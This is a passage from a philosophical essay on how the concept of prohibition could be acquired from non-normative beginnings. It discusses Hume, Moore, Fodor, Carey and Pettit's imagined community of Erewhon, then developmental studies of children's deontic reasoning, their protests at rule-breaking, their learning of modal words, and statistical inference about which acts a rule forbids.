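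If a word's role in decision and blame is enough for a shared concept, we can avoid attributing this mistake to them. A pluralist's view can be close to this one. According to van Gorkum, Francén Olinder thinks a concept counts as moral roughly because of its practical role, not its content. He could agree with a defender of the shared concept about how Ana and Ben use "forbidden" to decide what to do and whom to blame. Whether Ana and Ben then share a concept may partly depend on how we choose to use the word "concept".

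## Whether normative concepts can be learned from non-normative beginnings

Ana and Ben each had to acquire the concept of prohibition, and so did the first person to have it. It is not obvious how anyone could acquire it, because many philosophers think there is a gap between what is the case and what ought to be.

People who speak of a gap between "is" and "ought" may mean that nobody can deduce an ought from an is, that nobody can define "ought" in terms of what is the case, or that nobody could learn the concept without already having another normative concept. There are strong arguments for the claims about deduction and definition, but they leave open whether people can learn the concept from a non-normative starting point.

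### Deducing, defining and learning

The claim about deduction comes from David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume complained that moral writers say what is the case and then, without warning, start saying what ought to be. He thought they owed their readers an explanation of how the second kind of claim could follow from the first. On the usual reading, he meant that premises about what is the case never logically entail a conclusion about what ought to be. Ana can't deduce that pushing is required from the fact that it would save five people and kill one. She also needs a premise such as "whatever produces the most welfare is required", which Ben denies.

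The logician Arthur Prior showed in 1960 that Hume's claim needs qualifying. From "tea-drinking is common in England" we can deduce that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. If this either-or statement is normative, we have deduced an ought from an is. If it isn't, we can combine it with another non-normative premise, that tea-drinking is not common in England, and deduce that all New Zealanders ought to be shot. But nobody could find out what to do from such an argument. To know that the either-or statement is true, one must know either that tea-drinking is common, which rules out the other premise, or that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, which is the conclusion. Hume's claim therefore still holds for any deduction that might help Ana persuade Ben.

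The claim about definition comes from G. E. Moore's open question argument of 1903. Laskowski and Finlay set it out in five steps, where a closed question is roughly one whose answer is self-evidently yes:

1. If a description is a correct definition of "good", then competent users of the word will find it a closed question whether whatever fits the description is good.
2. There is no description for which this is a closed question.
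3. So no description is a correct definition of "good".
4. So the concept *good* is simple, and nobody can analyse it.
5. So goodness is a simple property, and nobody can analyse that either.

The same argument seems to work for "required", since Ben can grant that pushing would produce the most welfare and still sensibly ask whether it is required. The last step is a mistake, because a simple concept can pick out a complex property. Expressivists also reject the fourth step. They agree that no description defines "good", but say this is because the word has a different function from a description. Even the first step is doubtful. A child who can pick out circles may need time to see that all the points on a circle are equally far from its centre, although that is what a circle is.

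Even if Hume and Moore are right, it doesn't follow that nobody can learn normative concepts from a non-normative starting point. Pettit (2023), in *Reply to critics the birth of ethics*, makes a comparison with the word "I" that shows why. Philip Pettit might believe that PP is in danger without being alarmed, because he doesn't realise that he is PP. Facts stated without words like "I" and "here" don't entail that I am in danger, and no description that avoids such words defines "I". Yet small children learn the word by learning that each speaker uses it to refer to himself or herself.

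The comparison refutes the inference, but it doesn't explain how anyone learns "forbidden". We can state the rule for "I" in terms that a learner might already understand, since she needs only the idea of a speaker. It is much harder to state a rule for "forbidden" without using another normative word.

### Fodor's puzzle and Carey's reply

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a new concept of any kind. He assumed that learning a concept means forming and testing hypotheses about what falls under it. Suppose a newcomer hears her neighbours call stealing, lying and hitting "forbidden". She guesses that the word means "makes people angry", but gives this up when bad weather makes them angry and nobody calls it forbidden. She then tries "makes people angry with whoever did it". She has to frame each guess with concepts she already has.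 If the right guess is "must not be done", she can't make it unless she already has the concept of what must not be done. By testing hypotheses she can find out which of her concepts the word expresses, but she can't get a new one.

Fodor allowed that learners can build complex concepts out of simpler ones. This doesn't help the newcomer if Moore is right, because then no combination of her non-normative concepts amounts to a normative one. So Moore's conclusion supports the claim about learning if we also accept Fodor's assumption that all concept learning is hypothesis testing. But Fodor's argument also implied that people are born with most of their concepts, and critics thought it absurd that these might include *carburettor*.

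In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), the developmental psychologist Susan Carey rejected the assumption. Her main example is number. Many two-year-olds can recite "one, two, three, four, five" but will hand over a random handful of toys when asked for three. Over the following months they learn what "one" means, then "two", then "three". At about three and a half they realise that each word on the list stands for one more than the word before it, and they can then count out five toys or seven. Carey calls the memorised list a placeholder. The child learns how its symbols relate to one another before learning what they mean.

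Critics have replied that the child can't take the last step unless she can already think "one more", so perhaps she had the important concepts all along. That may be right about number, but the placeholder idea seems to suit normative concepts better. The newcomer could learn that people call an act "required" when they call its omission "forbidden", and that they scold people for doing "forbidden" things. She could learn this without a normative concept, just as she might learn the rules of a game she has no interest in playing. If having the concept consists partly in a disposition to let it guide one's decisions, as Wedgwood thinks, then she next has to start using "forbidden" to rule out acts of her own and to criticise other people's. This need not involve a better guess about what the word means. People acquire dispositions by practice and imitation as well as by testing hypotheses,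 so Fodor's puzzle doesn't show that she can't acquire this one. She may never take this step, and may go on recording what her neighbours call "forbidden", as Eklund's Martians would.

### Simple concepts and properties that cause nothing

Acquisition is hardest to explain for philosophers who accept all of Moore's conclusions, whom Laskowski and Finlay call primitivists. They hold that some normative concept, usually *good* or *reason*, is simple and picks out a simple property. They can't say that a learner acquires this concept by grasping its definition, because it has none. Philosophers who think, as Fodor did, that ordinary concepts are simple usually appeal to causes. For example, the concept *horse* comes to be about horses because horses cause people to have thoughts about them. But most primitivists deny that basic normative properties cause anything. On their view, a child who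 watches a fight may react to the noise, the blood and her parents' anger, but not to the fight's wrongness.

Primitivists may therefore have to accept nativism, the view that people are born with normative concepts, which goes back to Plato. Laskowski and Finlay point out that if we are born with these concepts, and the properties they are supposed to refer to have never affected us, it is hard to see why we should think they refer to anything. Natural selection might have favoured people with a concept of prohibition because they cooperated better, whether or not anything was really forbidden. Metaethicists tempted by nativism, such as Richard Joyce, have tended to be error theorists.

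A primitivist could try to avoid nativism by borrowing Wedgwood's account, on which the learner needs only the right disposition and the concept can refer to a property that has never affected her. But she would still need a reason to believe that anything makes her intentions correct.

Nativism, the view that people are born with normative concepts, differs from the more modest view that people are born with abilities, such as a tendency to resent being hurt, that help them acquire those concepts. The modest view is compatible with people having to learn the concepts themselves. Nativists also have to explain how a species without the concept of prohibition came to have children who are born with it.

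### Erewhon, from reports to pledges

Pettit (2015), in *The Birth of Ethics*, tries to show how a community could acquire normative concepts when nobody in it had any to pass on. He models his account on a familiar story about money. In a barter society, you may want my dog when I have no use for anything you can offer. People can trade more easily if everyone comes to accept some commodity, such as gold or tobacco, because everyone else will accept it. They then have money, and the concept of money, though nobody planned either.

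Pettit calls his imaginary community Erewhon. The Erewhonians are adults who mostly pursue their own welfare and that of their kin, and none of them has power over the others. They use language only to report facts, such as whether the berries on the hill are ripe. Pettit wants to show that people like this would almost inevitably develop ethics, which would mean that ethics requires only what a naturalist can accept.

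Each Erewhonian wants to rely on what other people say, and wants them to rely on what he says. If he misleads a neighbour, she may mislead him in return and warn everyone else about him. So nearly everyone tells the truth, partly because they expect to lose the good opinion of others if they lie. Pettit calls a regularity that people sustain in this way a social norm, and he expects norms against killing and violence to develop too. These norms don't yet involve an ought. The Erewhonians needn't approve of the regularity, or even notice it, and Pettit adds that a norm can be morally wrong, such as one of discriminating against women. When they think badly of a liar, they think that relying on him won't benefit them. In Hart's terms, they are obliged to tell the truth but don't have an obligation to.

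They can also make excuses. A man who wrongly reported ripe berries might explain that they looked ripe in the setting sun, or that somebody picked them before his neighbour got there. He wants to show that he is still worth relying on, not to escape blame, since nobody in Erewhon has the idea of blame yet.

People can make their words more credible by giving up some of these excuses. Suppose a woman says "I seem to believe that Jones is reliable", and then treats Jones as a liar. She can say that she misread her own mind, or that she has changed it. If she had said "Jones is reliable", she could still say that she had changed her mind, but hardly that she had been wrong about what she believed. Pettit calls this second way of speaking an avowal. It is riskier than a report of one's own mind, so listeners have more reason to trust it. The Erewhonians can also avow desires. If the things that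 attract a woman to hunting, such as the company or the thrill, will keep attracting her, she can confidently say that she wants to go.

It is less clear that avowals involve no normative notion. To avow a belief, an Erewhonian has to guard against what Pettit calls disrupters. A gambler may know that a run of black makes red no more likely, yet feel sure in the excitement of the casino that red is due. Once outside, he doesn't say that he had changed his mind. Pettit says that the excitement counts as a disrupter only because the gambler wouldn't offer it as an excuse, not because it breaks some rule of good reasoning. But the natural explanation of why he wouldn't offer it is that he thinks excitement is a bad reason to believe anything about a roulette wheel, which is a normative thought. Pettit can reply that the gambler is merely disposed to treat some influences differently from others.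 That is possible, but the disposition looks very much like the beginning of a concept of a good reason.

Someone who pledges to join a hunt also gives up the excuse of having changed her mind, though she can still plead a broken leg if she doesn't turn up. According to Pettit, people can pledge only intentions. Nobody can sensibly pledge to keep an ordinary belief, because new evidence may count against it. Nor can anyone pledge to go on preferring hunting to gathering, since a person who hunts only to keep her word no longer prefers it. But she can keep her intention to join the hunt even if it rains and the hunt no longer appeals to her, because pledging gave her the new motive of showing that others can rely on her word.

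A pledge resembles a promise, but it does not create an obligation. Pettit compares it to a bet in which the speaker stakes his reputation on what he will do. If the speaker broke the pledge without anyone finding out, he would lose nothing, and he lacks the concept he would need to think he had done something forbidden.

### Erewhon, from shared desires to obligation

The Erewhonians also start to speak for one another. When several of them are planning a hunt, one may say "We're all for hunting". If nobody objects, none of them can later use the excuse that the speaker misread his mind. Pettit calls this co-avowal, and thinks it happens in any useful conversation, because speakers constantly take for granted things that the others could reject. It works only if people respond to evidence and to attractive features in similar ways. Nobody could speak for the person in an example Pettit borrows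 from Anscombe, who wants a saucer of mud and can't say anything to make the desire intelligible.

Pettit says that the others authorise the speaker by keeping quiet. "Authorise" is usually a normative word, but here it means only that the others lose an excuse. The assumption that nobody in Erewhon has power over anyone else matters here, because in most real communities people sometimes keep quiet out of fear, and it would then be wrong to conclude that the speaker had spoken for them.

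A normative concept first appears when the Erewhonians begin to call things desirable. Pettit sets three conditions for having this concept. If one option is more desirable than another, there must be some further difference between them that makes it so. People must be able to judge that something is desirable without desiring it. And acting on a desire that conflicts with their judgement must normally count as a failure.

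In *The Birth of Ethics*, a review of Pettit's book based on his lectures, Phillips explains how avowal leads to the concept of desirability. Someone who avows a desire must think that the features of what she desires support that desire. She may avow a desire to hunt and later, in a bad mood, not feel like hunting, although the features that attracted her haven't changed. She can then distinguish what she wants at the moment from what those features support. To call hunting desirable is to say that its features support the desire to hunt.

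Many of these features attract only some people. A hunt may be desirable to one family because it will feed their children, while another family wants the same meat. To reach the concept of the morally desirable, the Erewhonians have to set aside features that would bring them into conflict and ask what is desirable from everyone's point of view. Pettit calls this multilateral desirability. McPherson and Plunkett (2023), in *Counterfactual genealogy and metaethics in Pettit's The Birth of Ethics*, illustrate it with love. Most people want love and don't mind others finding it too, but a jealous Romeo who sees Juliet with someone else will not treat her love as multilaterally desirable.

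Whether Pettit has derived an ought depends mainly on the condition about failure. In his reply to critics, Pettit says that people who make commitments fail to function properly when they act on a passing desire and ignore the attractive features that support those commitments. But a machine also fails to function properly when nobody oils it, and Anscombe's ordinary "ought" was enough to describe that. It is not yet clear that the Erewhonians have the idea of something a person must not do, as well as a standard by which they can do badly.

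The Erewhonians get closer to the concept of requirement when they hold one another responsible. They need a response to bad behaviour that is serious but milder than driving the offender out. According to Phillips, Pettit thinks they would find it in the words "You could have done otherwise". Speakers would come to use these words to say that the offender was able to act differently, to urge him, too late, to have done so, and to reprimand him, all at once. The Erewhonians can then define an obligatory act as the morally most desirable of the options that don't demand too much of the agent. The concept of requirement therefore comes last, after the practice of holding people to account, as accountability theories of wrongness would lead us to expect.

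In the early days of Erewhon, a man whose neighbour deceived him would stop relying on her, or deceive her in return to teach her a lesson. When he reprimands her now, he appeals to a standard that she has accepted too, and he drops the complaint if he learns that she couldn't have met it. We have good reason to say that people who do this have a concept of something very like wrongdoing. But the definition of obligation contains the words "too much", and an Erewhonian could not apply them without a view about how much sacrifice people may demand of one another. Ana would say that there is no limit. Pettit can leave that question open, because a shared concept shouldn't settle it.

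Two Erewhonians could disagree about the footbridge just as Ana and Ben do. Pettit expects them to agree that it is morally desirable to tell the truth and avoid violence and fraud in ordinary cases. But he admits that they may weigh the relevant features differently, and so may not agree about everything. Adam Lerner objects that they would then be talking about different things. If one calls an arrangement desirable because it reduces pain and another because it keeps the peace, each seems to mean a different property by "desirable". Pettit replies that both mean that the arrangement has some feature or other that would reliably attract people on every side, and that they disagree only about which feature that is. He compares this to the advice to do as the Romans do when in Rome, which people can understand in the same way without agreeing about what the Romans do.

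### What an imaginary history can show

Pettit wants his story to support the view that moral properties are real and natural, but McPherson and Plunkett doubt that it can. Suppose an Erewhonian says, "I see that this is multilaterally desirable, but is it ethically desirable?" If this is an open question for the Erewhonians, Moore's argument is as much of a problem for naturalists in Erewhon as it is here, so imagining Erewhon gains us nothing. If it is a closed question for them, they probably don't have our concept, so we can learn little about ours from their story. McPherson and Plunkett construct similar dilemmas from the main arguments for error theory and for non-naturalism.

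Pettit answers that he never meant to define "desirable". He says his story gives the conditions in which people could acquire the concept, not those in which it applies, much as we can explain how someone learns "I" without defining it. He also thinks we know what Erewhonian moral language is because we know how it came about. By comparison, a small device might set fallen bottles upright but knock some of them off the table. If we learn that its designer only wanted upright bottles and couldn't prevent the accidents, we know what the device is for. But Erewhon has no designer, and an expressivist can accept every event in the story and still say that the Erewhonians have learned to express shared attitudes, not to describe a property.

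The dilemma is less serious if we only want to know whether people can acquire normative concepts from a non-normative starting point. If the Erewhonians find the question open, they have acquired a concept that resists definition as ours does, although they began without one. This is enough to show that such learning is possible, whether the concept describes a property or expresses a plan. If they find the question closed, there is still a problem, because they might have learned only a word for what everybody can agree to want.

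Phillips raises a related objection. We could tell a story like Pettit's about people who had no words for large numbers and found it useful to count their herds, or about people who came to believe in gods because believers kept their word. Neither story would show that numbers or gods are part of the natural world. Pettit replies that the story about gods explains why people would make a mistake, while his own explains how they could come to notice features that are really there. Whether or not this reply succeeds, the example of the gods suggests that people can learn a concept even if nothing falls under it. An error theorist could therefore accept that the Erewhonians have learned the concept of prohibition and still deny that anything is forbidden.

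McPherson and Plunkett also ask why we should learn anything from these particular starting conditions. In some theories of the social contract, ethical norms exist to solve problems of cooperation that the Erewhonians have largely solved before the story begins. A slightly different community might have developed different concepts, or passed through a stage that fits expressivism better. Pettit answers that the Erewhonians have to resemble us if we are to learn about ourselves from them, and that he knows of no plausible rival story. Another critic, Manuel Vargas, thinks the story should match what really happened. Pettit replies that even if our own concepts came from one inspired teacher, it would still be important to know that people would almost certainly have developed them anyway. The story doesn't have to be accurate or inevitable to show that normative concepts can be learned from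 non-normative beginnings, because one possible route is enough.

A more serious worry is that Pettit may not have described a possible route. He says that we can check the story by imagining ourselves in Erewhon and noticing that we would come to think of some things as desirable. But we already have that concept. When we imagine having avowed a desire that we no longer feel, we may ourselves supply the thought that we ought to act on it. Pettit carefully keeps normative notions out of his description of the early Erewhonians, but his readers can't easily set aside their own. Someone who lacked normative concepts would provide a better test.

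### Starting with rules, or with working together

Other naturalists have tried to describe what actually happened. Pettit complains that many histories of ethics explain how people came to behave altruistically but not how they came to have ethical concepts. He makes an exception for the philosopher Philip Kitcher's *The Ethical Project* (2011). Kitcher starts with small bands whose members cared about one another, but not reliably. When they failed to help or share, quarrels followed, and restoring peace took a great deal of time. To remedy this, members of a band discussed how to behave and made rules. They learned to hold back when a rule required it, at first perhaps only from fear of punishment. Over many generations, groups tried out different rules and kept or copied those that worked.

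Prohibition comes near the beginning of Kitcher's account and at the end of Pettit's, after desirability and responsibility. Kitcher's order seems more natural for the deontic concepts, since "don't take his food" is a simpler thought than "sharing is desirable from every point of view". But someone who obeys a rule only from fear is like the gunman's victim, so Kitcher has to explain how people came to see a rule as more than a threat. He points out that they developed feelings such as guilt and that the group's members had made the rules together. Pettit can more easily explain why people would accept the standards others apply to them, because they have already avowed those standards.

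The psychologist Michael Tomasello, who wrote a commentary for Pettit's book, studies how morality actually evolved. Phillips notes that he and Pettit assume different amounts of altruism at the start. They also put the stages of development in a different order. In *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016), Tomasello argues that early humans had to find food together or starve, which made them cooperative before they had a language like ours. Two hunters who depended on each other came to think of themselves as "we". Each understood what both roles in the hunt demanded, and could protest if the other didn't do his part. They needed only pointing and gestures to do this.

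If Tomasello is right, people who could talk as the Erewhonians do would already have known how to hold a partner to a task. Pettit agrees that people probably never used language only for reports. He says that his selfish adults are a worst case, and that if even they would develop ethics, more sociable people would do so more easily. This is a good answer to the objection that real people are less selfish, but a weaker answer to the objection about language, because giving the Erewhonians a full language at the start assumes a lot. Speakers correct one another's words, and an Erewhonian who says "that's not what 'ripe' means" may already be saying how someone ought to speak. Gibbard, who thinks that claims about meaning are normative, would say that she is. Pettit would have to describe her correction as merely an attempt to keep the language useful to her.

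Everyone today learns the concept of prohibition differently from the Erewhonians in Pettit's story. A child is born among people who already have the concept and use it on her before she can speak. She can therefore copy a practice that the Erewhonians had to create, and she begins with attachments to particular people, which Pettit leaves out.

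## How children learn what must and must not be done

Unlike Pettit's Erewhonians, who had to invent prohibition, a child only has to work out what the adults around her are doing when they say "no", "you mustn't" and "that's not how we do it". By the age of three she can often spot someone breaking a rule she has just heard, and she may tell him to stop. It is harder to say whether she has Ana and Ben's concept, because she could do much of this just by learning what adults dislike.

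### The child without a coat

Cummins (1996), in *Evidence for the Innateness of Deontic Reasoning*, describes how Paul Harris and María Núñez, in the 1990s, told three- and four-year-olds stories containing a rule such as "If you play outside, you must wear a coat." They showed each child four pictures of someone outdoors with a coat, outdoors without one, indoors with a coat and indoors without one. They then asked the child to point to the picture in which the character was being naughty and not doing what he or she was supposed to do. In another version the sentence was only a claim, "If Sally plays outside, she always wears a coat", and the child had to find the picture in which Sally was not doing what she had said. The same picture was correct in both versions, but children chose it more often when the sentence was a rule. They could also usually explain that choice by saying that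 the character hadn't done what was needed before going out. When the sentence was a claim, they tended to say things like "It's just that one."

Cummins found a similar difference in her own experiments. Some toy mice were in a house and others were in the backyard. Some of them squeaked when squeezed, and a cat chased any mouse it heard. One group of children heard Minnie Mouse say that all squeaky mice *are* in the house, and had to choose which mice to squeeze to find out whether she was wrong. The other group heard Queen Minnie say that all squeaky mice *must stay* in the house, and had to choose which mice to squeeze to make sure that none were disobeying. Both groups needed to squeeze the mice in the backyard. With the Queen's rule, 82% of four-year-olds and 64% of three-year-olds chose those mice. With the claim, only 32% of four-year-olds and 35% of three-year-olds did.

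Adults show the same pattern on a harder task. Four cards each have a destination on one side and a means of transport on the other, and the visible sides show "Phoenix", "Tucson", "train" and "car". When asked to check a friend's claim that people who go to Phoenix travel by train, most people turn over "Phoenix" and "train". They should turn over "car" instead of "train", since it might have "Phoenix" on the back. When asked to check compliance with a law that people going to Phoenix *must* travel by train, most people see at once that they should turn over "car". Cummins concludes that humans are born with a mental module for reasoning about what is permitted, required and forbidden, whose main function is to detect violations.

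The evidence from children has since become weaker. *Deontic and epistemic reasoning in children* (2011) repeated both experiments with 56 three- and four-year-olds. The coat result was replicated at both ages, but the mouse result only among the four-year-olds. Without the Queen as an authority figure, 16 four-year-olds did no better with the rule than with the claim, although seven-year-olds and adults still did better with the rule. The coat task gave the same result when 28 three- and four-year-olds tried it without an authority figure.

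The samples are small, but they suggest that preschoolers may easily notice disobedience before they can easily notice that someone has broken a rule. The gunman's victim in Hart's example also knows exactly what would count as disobeying. If a three-year-old's "must" only meant "someone big has said so", she would be following orders, and she could not understand Ben when he says that pushing the stranger is forbidden whatever anyone has ordered.

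### Telling a puppet off

Children also complain about violations that do them no harm. In *The Sources of Normativity* (Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello, 2008), an adult used unfamiliar objects to show children a game with an invented name, "daxing", in which a player pushed a block across a board and into a gutter with a wooden bat. The adult also tipped the board so that the block slid in, and treated this as an accidental mistake. Then a puppet called Max, worked by a second experimenter, said he was going to dax and tipped the board. In the control condition, the adult had shown the same two actions without naming a game or calling either a mistake, and Max said only that he was going to show the child something.

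The researchers tested 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds. They counted protests like "No! It does not go like this!" as normative and ones like "Take the stick!" as merely imperative, since a child might say the second because she likes sticks. Three-year-olds made more normative protests when Max made a mistake in the game than when he did the same thing outside it. Two-year-olds showed no such difference in normative protests, but they did protest more at mistakes when the researchers counted both kinds together.

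A further experiment makes it less likely that the children simply preferred one action. Another 24 three-year-olds learned a game in which building blocks went into holes in a wall. Max then began building with the blocks in the ordinary way, after saying either that he would play the game too or that he would rather build. The game and Max's actions were the same in both conditions, but the children protested far more when he had said he would play. Two-year-olds also protested more in that condition, with a simpler game, but only with imperatives. Some of the children who kept quiet may have noticed the mistake, because those who had been slow to correct Max in the warm-up tasks also protested less later.

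The result is striking because a child who objects only when Max has said that he is playing must be keeping track of more than what he does. But she might be objecting because he said he would do one thing and did another. In *Young children's protest*, Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015) ask how much such protests can tell us about an early understanding of norms. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* goes further and argues that the rules of a game are not social norms. The rules of daxing define what daxing is, so someone who breaks them has failed to dax, whereas someone who hits another child has not failed to perform an activity defined by rules.

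Children also enforce ways of playing that no adult has shown them. Wolf, Iva and colleagues (2026), in *Young children enforce self-created norms promiscuously*, had 128 five-year-olds and 64 three-year-olds make up their own way of playing with a toy while some puppets were present. A new puppet then played differently. The five-year-olds protested about equally often whether they had invented their way with others or alone, and even when they had also played alone. The three-year-olds protested too, though less often. It apparently made no difference whether the instructions mentioned a game with rules or just a way to play.

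This is evidence against the suggestion that young children only understand orders, because nobody had ordered anything. It also casts some doubt on whether they have the adult concept, because an adult who arranges her own bookshelf by colour doesn't usually think that a visitor who arranges books by author has done something wrong. Either the children see requirements where there are none, or they are protesting because they want things to stay the same.

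### Rules that Max can't opt out of

Max could escape criticism by saying that he wasn't playing, but that excuse doesn't work for hitting someone, and three-year-olds seem to know it. Josephs and Rakoczy (2016) showed 48 of them a puppet that said it was either joining an activity or opting out, then followed or broke a rule. The children treated opting out as an excuse for breaking a conventional rule but not a moral one.

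The psychologists Elliot Turiel and Judith Smetana used interviews to distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. An interviewer describes a breach, such as one child hitting another or a child leaving a toy in the wrong place, and asks how bad it was. She then asks why it was wrong, and whether it would be all right at another school, if there were no rule against it, or if the teacher allowed it. According to *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2007), early studies found that people thought hitting was wrong everywhere, whatever the teacher said, because it hurt someone, but that the rule about toys held only where people had adopted it. Smetana found the beginnings of this pattern in preschoolers in 1981.

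Children may learn the difference between moral and conventional rules from what happens after a violation. Nucci and Turiel (1978), in *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Preschool Children*, observed incidents in ten preschools and questioned children who had seen them. The children's classification of an event as moral or conventional matched the researchers' 83% of the time. When one child hits another, the victim cries or hits back, so a witness can see what is wrong with hitting without being told a rule, whereas usually only the teacher minds when a child sits in the wrong place at snack time.

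Four-year-olds draw the distinction less clearly than these studies suggest. *No Fair!*, a recent study of children's ideas of fairness, asked children whether various acts would be okay if the teacher said so. They answered that the act would still not be okay 70% of the time for moral breaches and 64% of the time for conventional ones, a difference that was not statistically reliable. Many four-year-olds apparently think that even a teacher can't make it all right to break a rule of etiquette.

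A larger challenge comes from other cultures. In 1987 Richard Shweder and colleagues reported that many of the children and adults they interviewed in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar regarded certain rules about food, dress and mourning as binding everywhere and beyond anyone's power to change. Americans would call such rules customs. Turiel and his colleagues answered that the two groups had different beliefs about the facts. If eating chicken just after a father's death harms his soul, a rule against it protects someone, just as the rule against hitting does.

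In a 1993 study, Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias interviewed adults and children in Brazil and Philadelphia about stories in which nobody seemed to suffer, such as one about a family that eats its dog after a car has killed it. College students in Philadelphia mostly treated such acts as a matter of custom or personal choice. Poorer participants, especially in Brazil, more often said that someone should stop or punish the people involved, and that the act would be wrong even in a country where it was customary. Many of them said this while admitting that the act harmed nobody.

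So it is doubtful that every child treats only harmful acts as forbidden whatever anyone says. But all these people seem able to think of an act as forbidden in that way, and they differ about which acts are. This is a difference in conception, and Ana and Ben could have grown up with different conceptions. If the idea of wrongness had to include harm, rather as Foot thought, the people who condemned eating the dog would be using a different concept, which is hard to believe.

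### Which word means "must"

To discuss what must and must not be done, a child has to learn which words express requirement and which express permission. This looks hard, because whatever is required is also permitted (the consistency principle). Suppose she guesses that "have to" means "be allowed to". When her mother says "You have to wash your hands", she takes this to mean that washing is allowed. That is true, so nothing reveals her mistake. If she instead guesses that "can" means "must", she will find out sooner. She hears "You can have a biscuit", believes that she must eat one, and notices that nobody minds when she doesn't.

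Linguists call this a subset problem, because the situations in which a stronger word is true are a subset of those in which a weaker word is true. Dieuleveut (2021), in *Finding modal force*, discusses three ways children might solve it. They might favour the stronger meaning until they hear the word used for something optional. They might rely on negation, which reverses which word makes the stronger claim. If "have to" meant "be allowed to", then "You don't have to finish your peas" would forbid the child to finish them, and she can see that it doesn't. Or they might work out what the speaker is likely to mean from the situation. Parents often say "you can" in response to a child's wish, and "you have to" when a child is trying to run away.

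In *Learning modal force*, Dieuleveut, van Dooren and colleagues studied how much children can learn about a modal word from the situation in which it is used. They examined recorded speech by two-year-olds and their mothers, and used the Human Simulation Paradigm, in which adults try to guess a missing word from the conversation around it. They concluded that the subset problem is more a logical problem than a practical one for children, because the talk around a modal word gives enough clues to whether it expresses permission or requirement. Negation may also help. In Dieuleveut's preliminary results, how often children heard necessity words with negation predicted how early they used these words correctly. The total amount of talk with modal words also predicted this, but the frequency of any particular word did not.

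Even with good clues, children take years to learn stronger words such as "must" and "have to". Dieuleveut, Cournane and Hacquard (2023) report that by the age of two, English-speaking children use "can" often and much as adults do. They start to use "have to" later and less often, and use it where an adult would say "can". Dieuleveut, Cournane and Hacquard (2021) report in *Finding the force* that until at least the age of four, children also accept "must" for things that are only possible, and "might" for things that adults would call necessary. Researchers usually attribute these errors to immature reasoning about what speakers mean, or to immature concepts.

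A child who understands "can" and "not" could in principle work out "have to" from them, just as deontic logicians define requirement using permission and negation. Two-year-olds know both words but don't seem to combine them this way. They may well learn permission and prohibition first and requirement later. "Can" and "have to" also describe ability and practical necessity, as when a child hears that she can reach the shelf or has to push hard to open the door. Even perfect use of "have to" would therefore not show that she understood duties.

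### How many kinds of act does a rule cover?

A child who knows that "mustn't" means "must not" still has to learn which acts are forbidden. Parents state some rules, but often they only object to particular acts, and many different rules would forbid any given set of acts. A child who hears "no" after throwing a cup might conclude that she mustn't throw cups, or throw anything, or make a noise at breakfast. The philosopher Shaun Nichols has argued that children choose among such rules by a kind of statistical inference and don't need inborn moral principles to do so.

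His main tool is the size principle, which Peterson (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, states as the idea that hypotheses covering fewer things should count for more. Let *h* be a possible rule and let |*h*| be the number of kinds of act it forbids. If each example of a violation is equally likely to be any kind of act that the rule forbids, then the probability of getting *n* particular examples is

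P(examples | *h*) = (1/|*h*|)ⁿ

as long as the rule forbids all of them. If it doesn't, the probability is zero.

Suppose a narrow rule forbids 4 kinds of act and a wide rule forbids 12, including those 4. A child sees three violations, all of kinds that both rules forbid. If the narrow rule is the real one, the probability of those examples is (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. If the wide rule is the real one, it is (1/12)³, or 1 in 1,728, so the examples favour the narrow rule by 27 to 1. Both rules fit everything the child has seen, but if the wide rule were the real one, she would probably have seen a violation of one of the other 8 kinds.

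Even if a child starts out thinking the wide rule three times as likely, the three examples leave her favouring the narrow rule by 27/3, or 9 to 1. This reasoning works only if the examples are a fair sample of violations. If she sees only what happens at breakfast, she will see no violations in the garden under either rule. Peterson adds that it is far from settled how generally human learning follows the size principle.

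*Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, by Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, uses the principle to explain why children might end up with rules narrower than a utilitarian's. Many moral rules forbid doing something but not allowing it to happen. Suppose a nursery has a rule about toys on a shelf. The rule might only forbid children from putting toys there, or it might also forbid them from leaving toys there when they notice them. Psychologists call the first kind of rule act-based and the second consequence-based. Everything that breaks the act-based rule also breaks the consequence-based one, so a child who only ever sees adults object to putting toys on the shelf should come to favour the narrower, act-based reading.

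The experiments partly supported this, but participants learned faster than the size principle alone can explain. Ayars and Nichols (2017) report in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that a single example of someone intentionally causing the outcome was enough for people to infer that a new rule was act-based. With the numbers above, one example would favour the narrow rule by only 3 to 1. Perhaps people are born expecting rules to be act-based. Ayars and Nichols propose instead that people have learned to expect it, because most of the rules they have met were of that kind. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called a belief of this sort an overhypothesis. Someone who has drawn only single-coloured handfuls from several bags of marbles will guess the colour of all the marbles in a new bag from just one. Similarly, someone who has learned twenty act-based rules needs only one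 example to guess that the next is act-based too. Both explanations fit the results from adults, who have already learned many rules. If the expectation is learned, though, it should weaken in people who have met many consequence-based rules.

Learners also need to know what to think about acts that no rule mentions. Nichols suggests in *Rational rules* that people could infer this too from how others teach them. If a teacher lists the forbidden acts, the rest are presumably permitted, and if she lists the permitted acts, the rest are presumably forbidden. *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026) tested this with 115 adults and 120 children aged four to six. Both groups broadly made these inferences, but until the age of five, children who had learned only prohibitions were reluctant to say that an unmentioned act was permitted. They knew what the rules forbade but seemed to suspect that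 there were other rules. The same caution might explain why younger children protest so readily at puppets.

### The same learner as Ana and as Ben

Suppose that Ana and Ben were born with identical abilities and reason exactly as Nichols describes. Each considers a narrow rule against causing harm, which covers 4 kinds of act, and a wide rule against causing harm or letting it happen, which covers 12. As a child, Ben gets into trouble for hitting, for pushing and for breaking a friend's toy. He favours the narrow rule by 27 to 1. Ana also gets into trouble for hitting and pushing, and for saying nothing when her baby brother crawled towards the stairs. The narrow rule doesn't forbid that, so its probability drops to zero for her.

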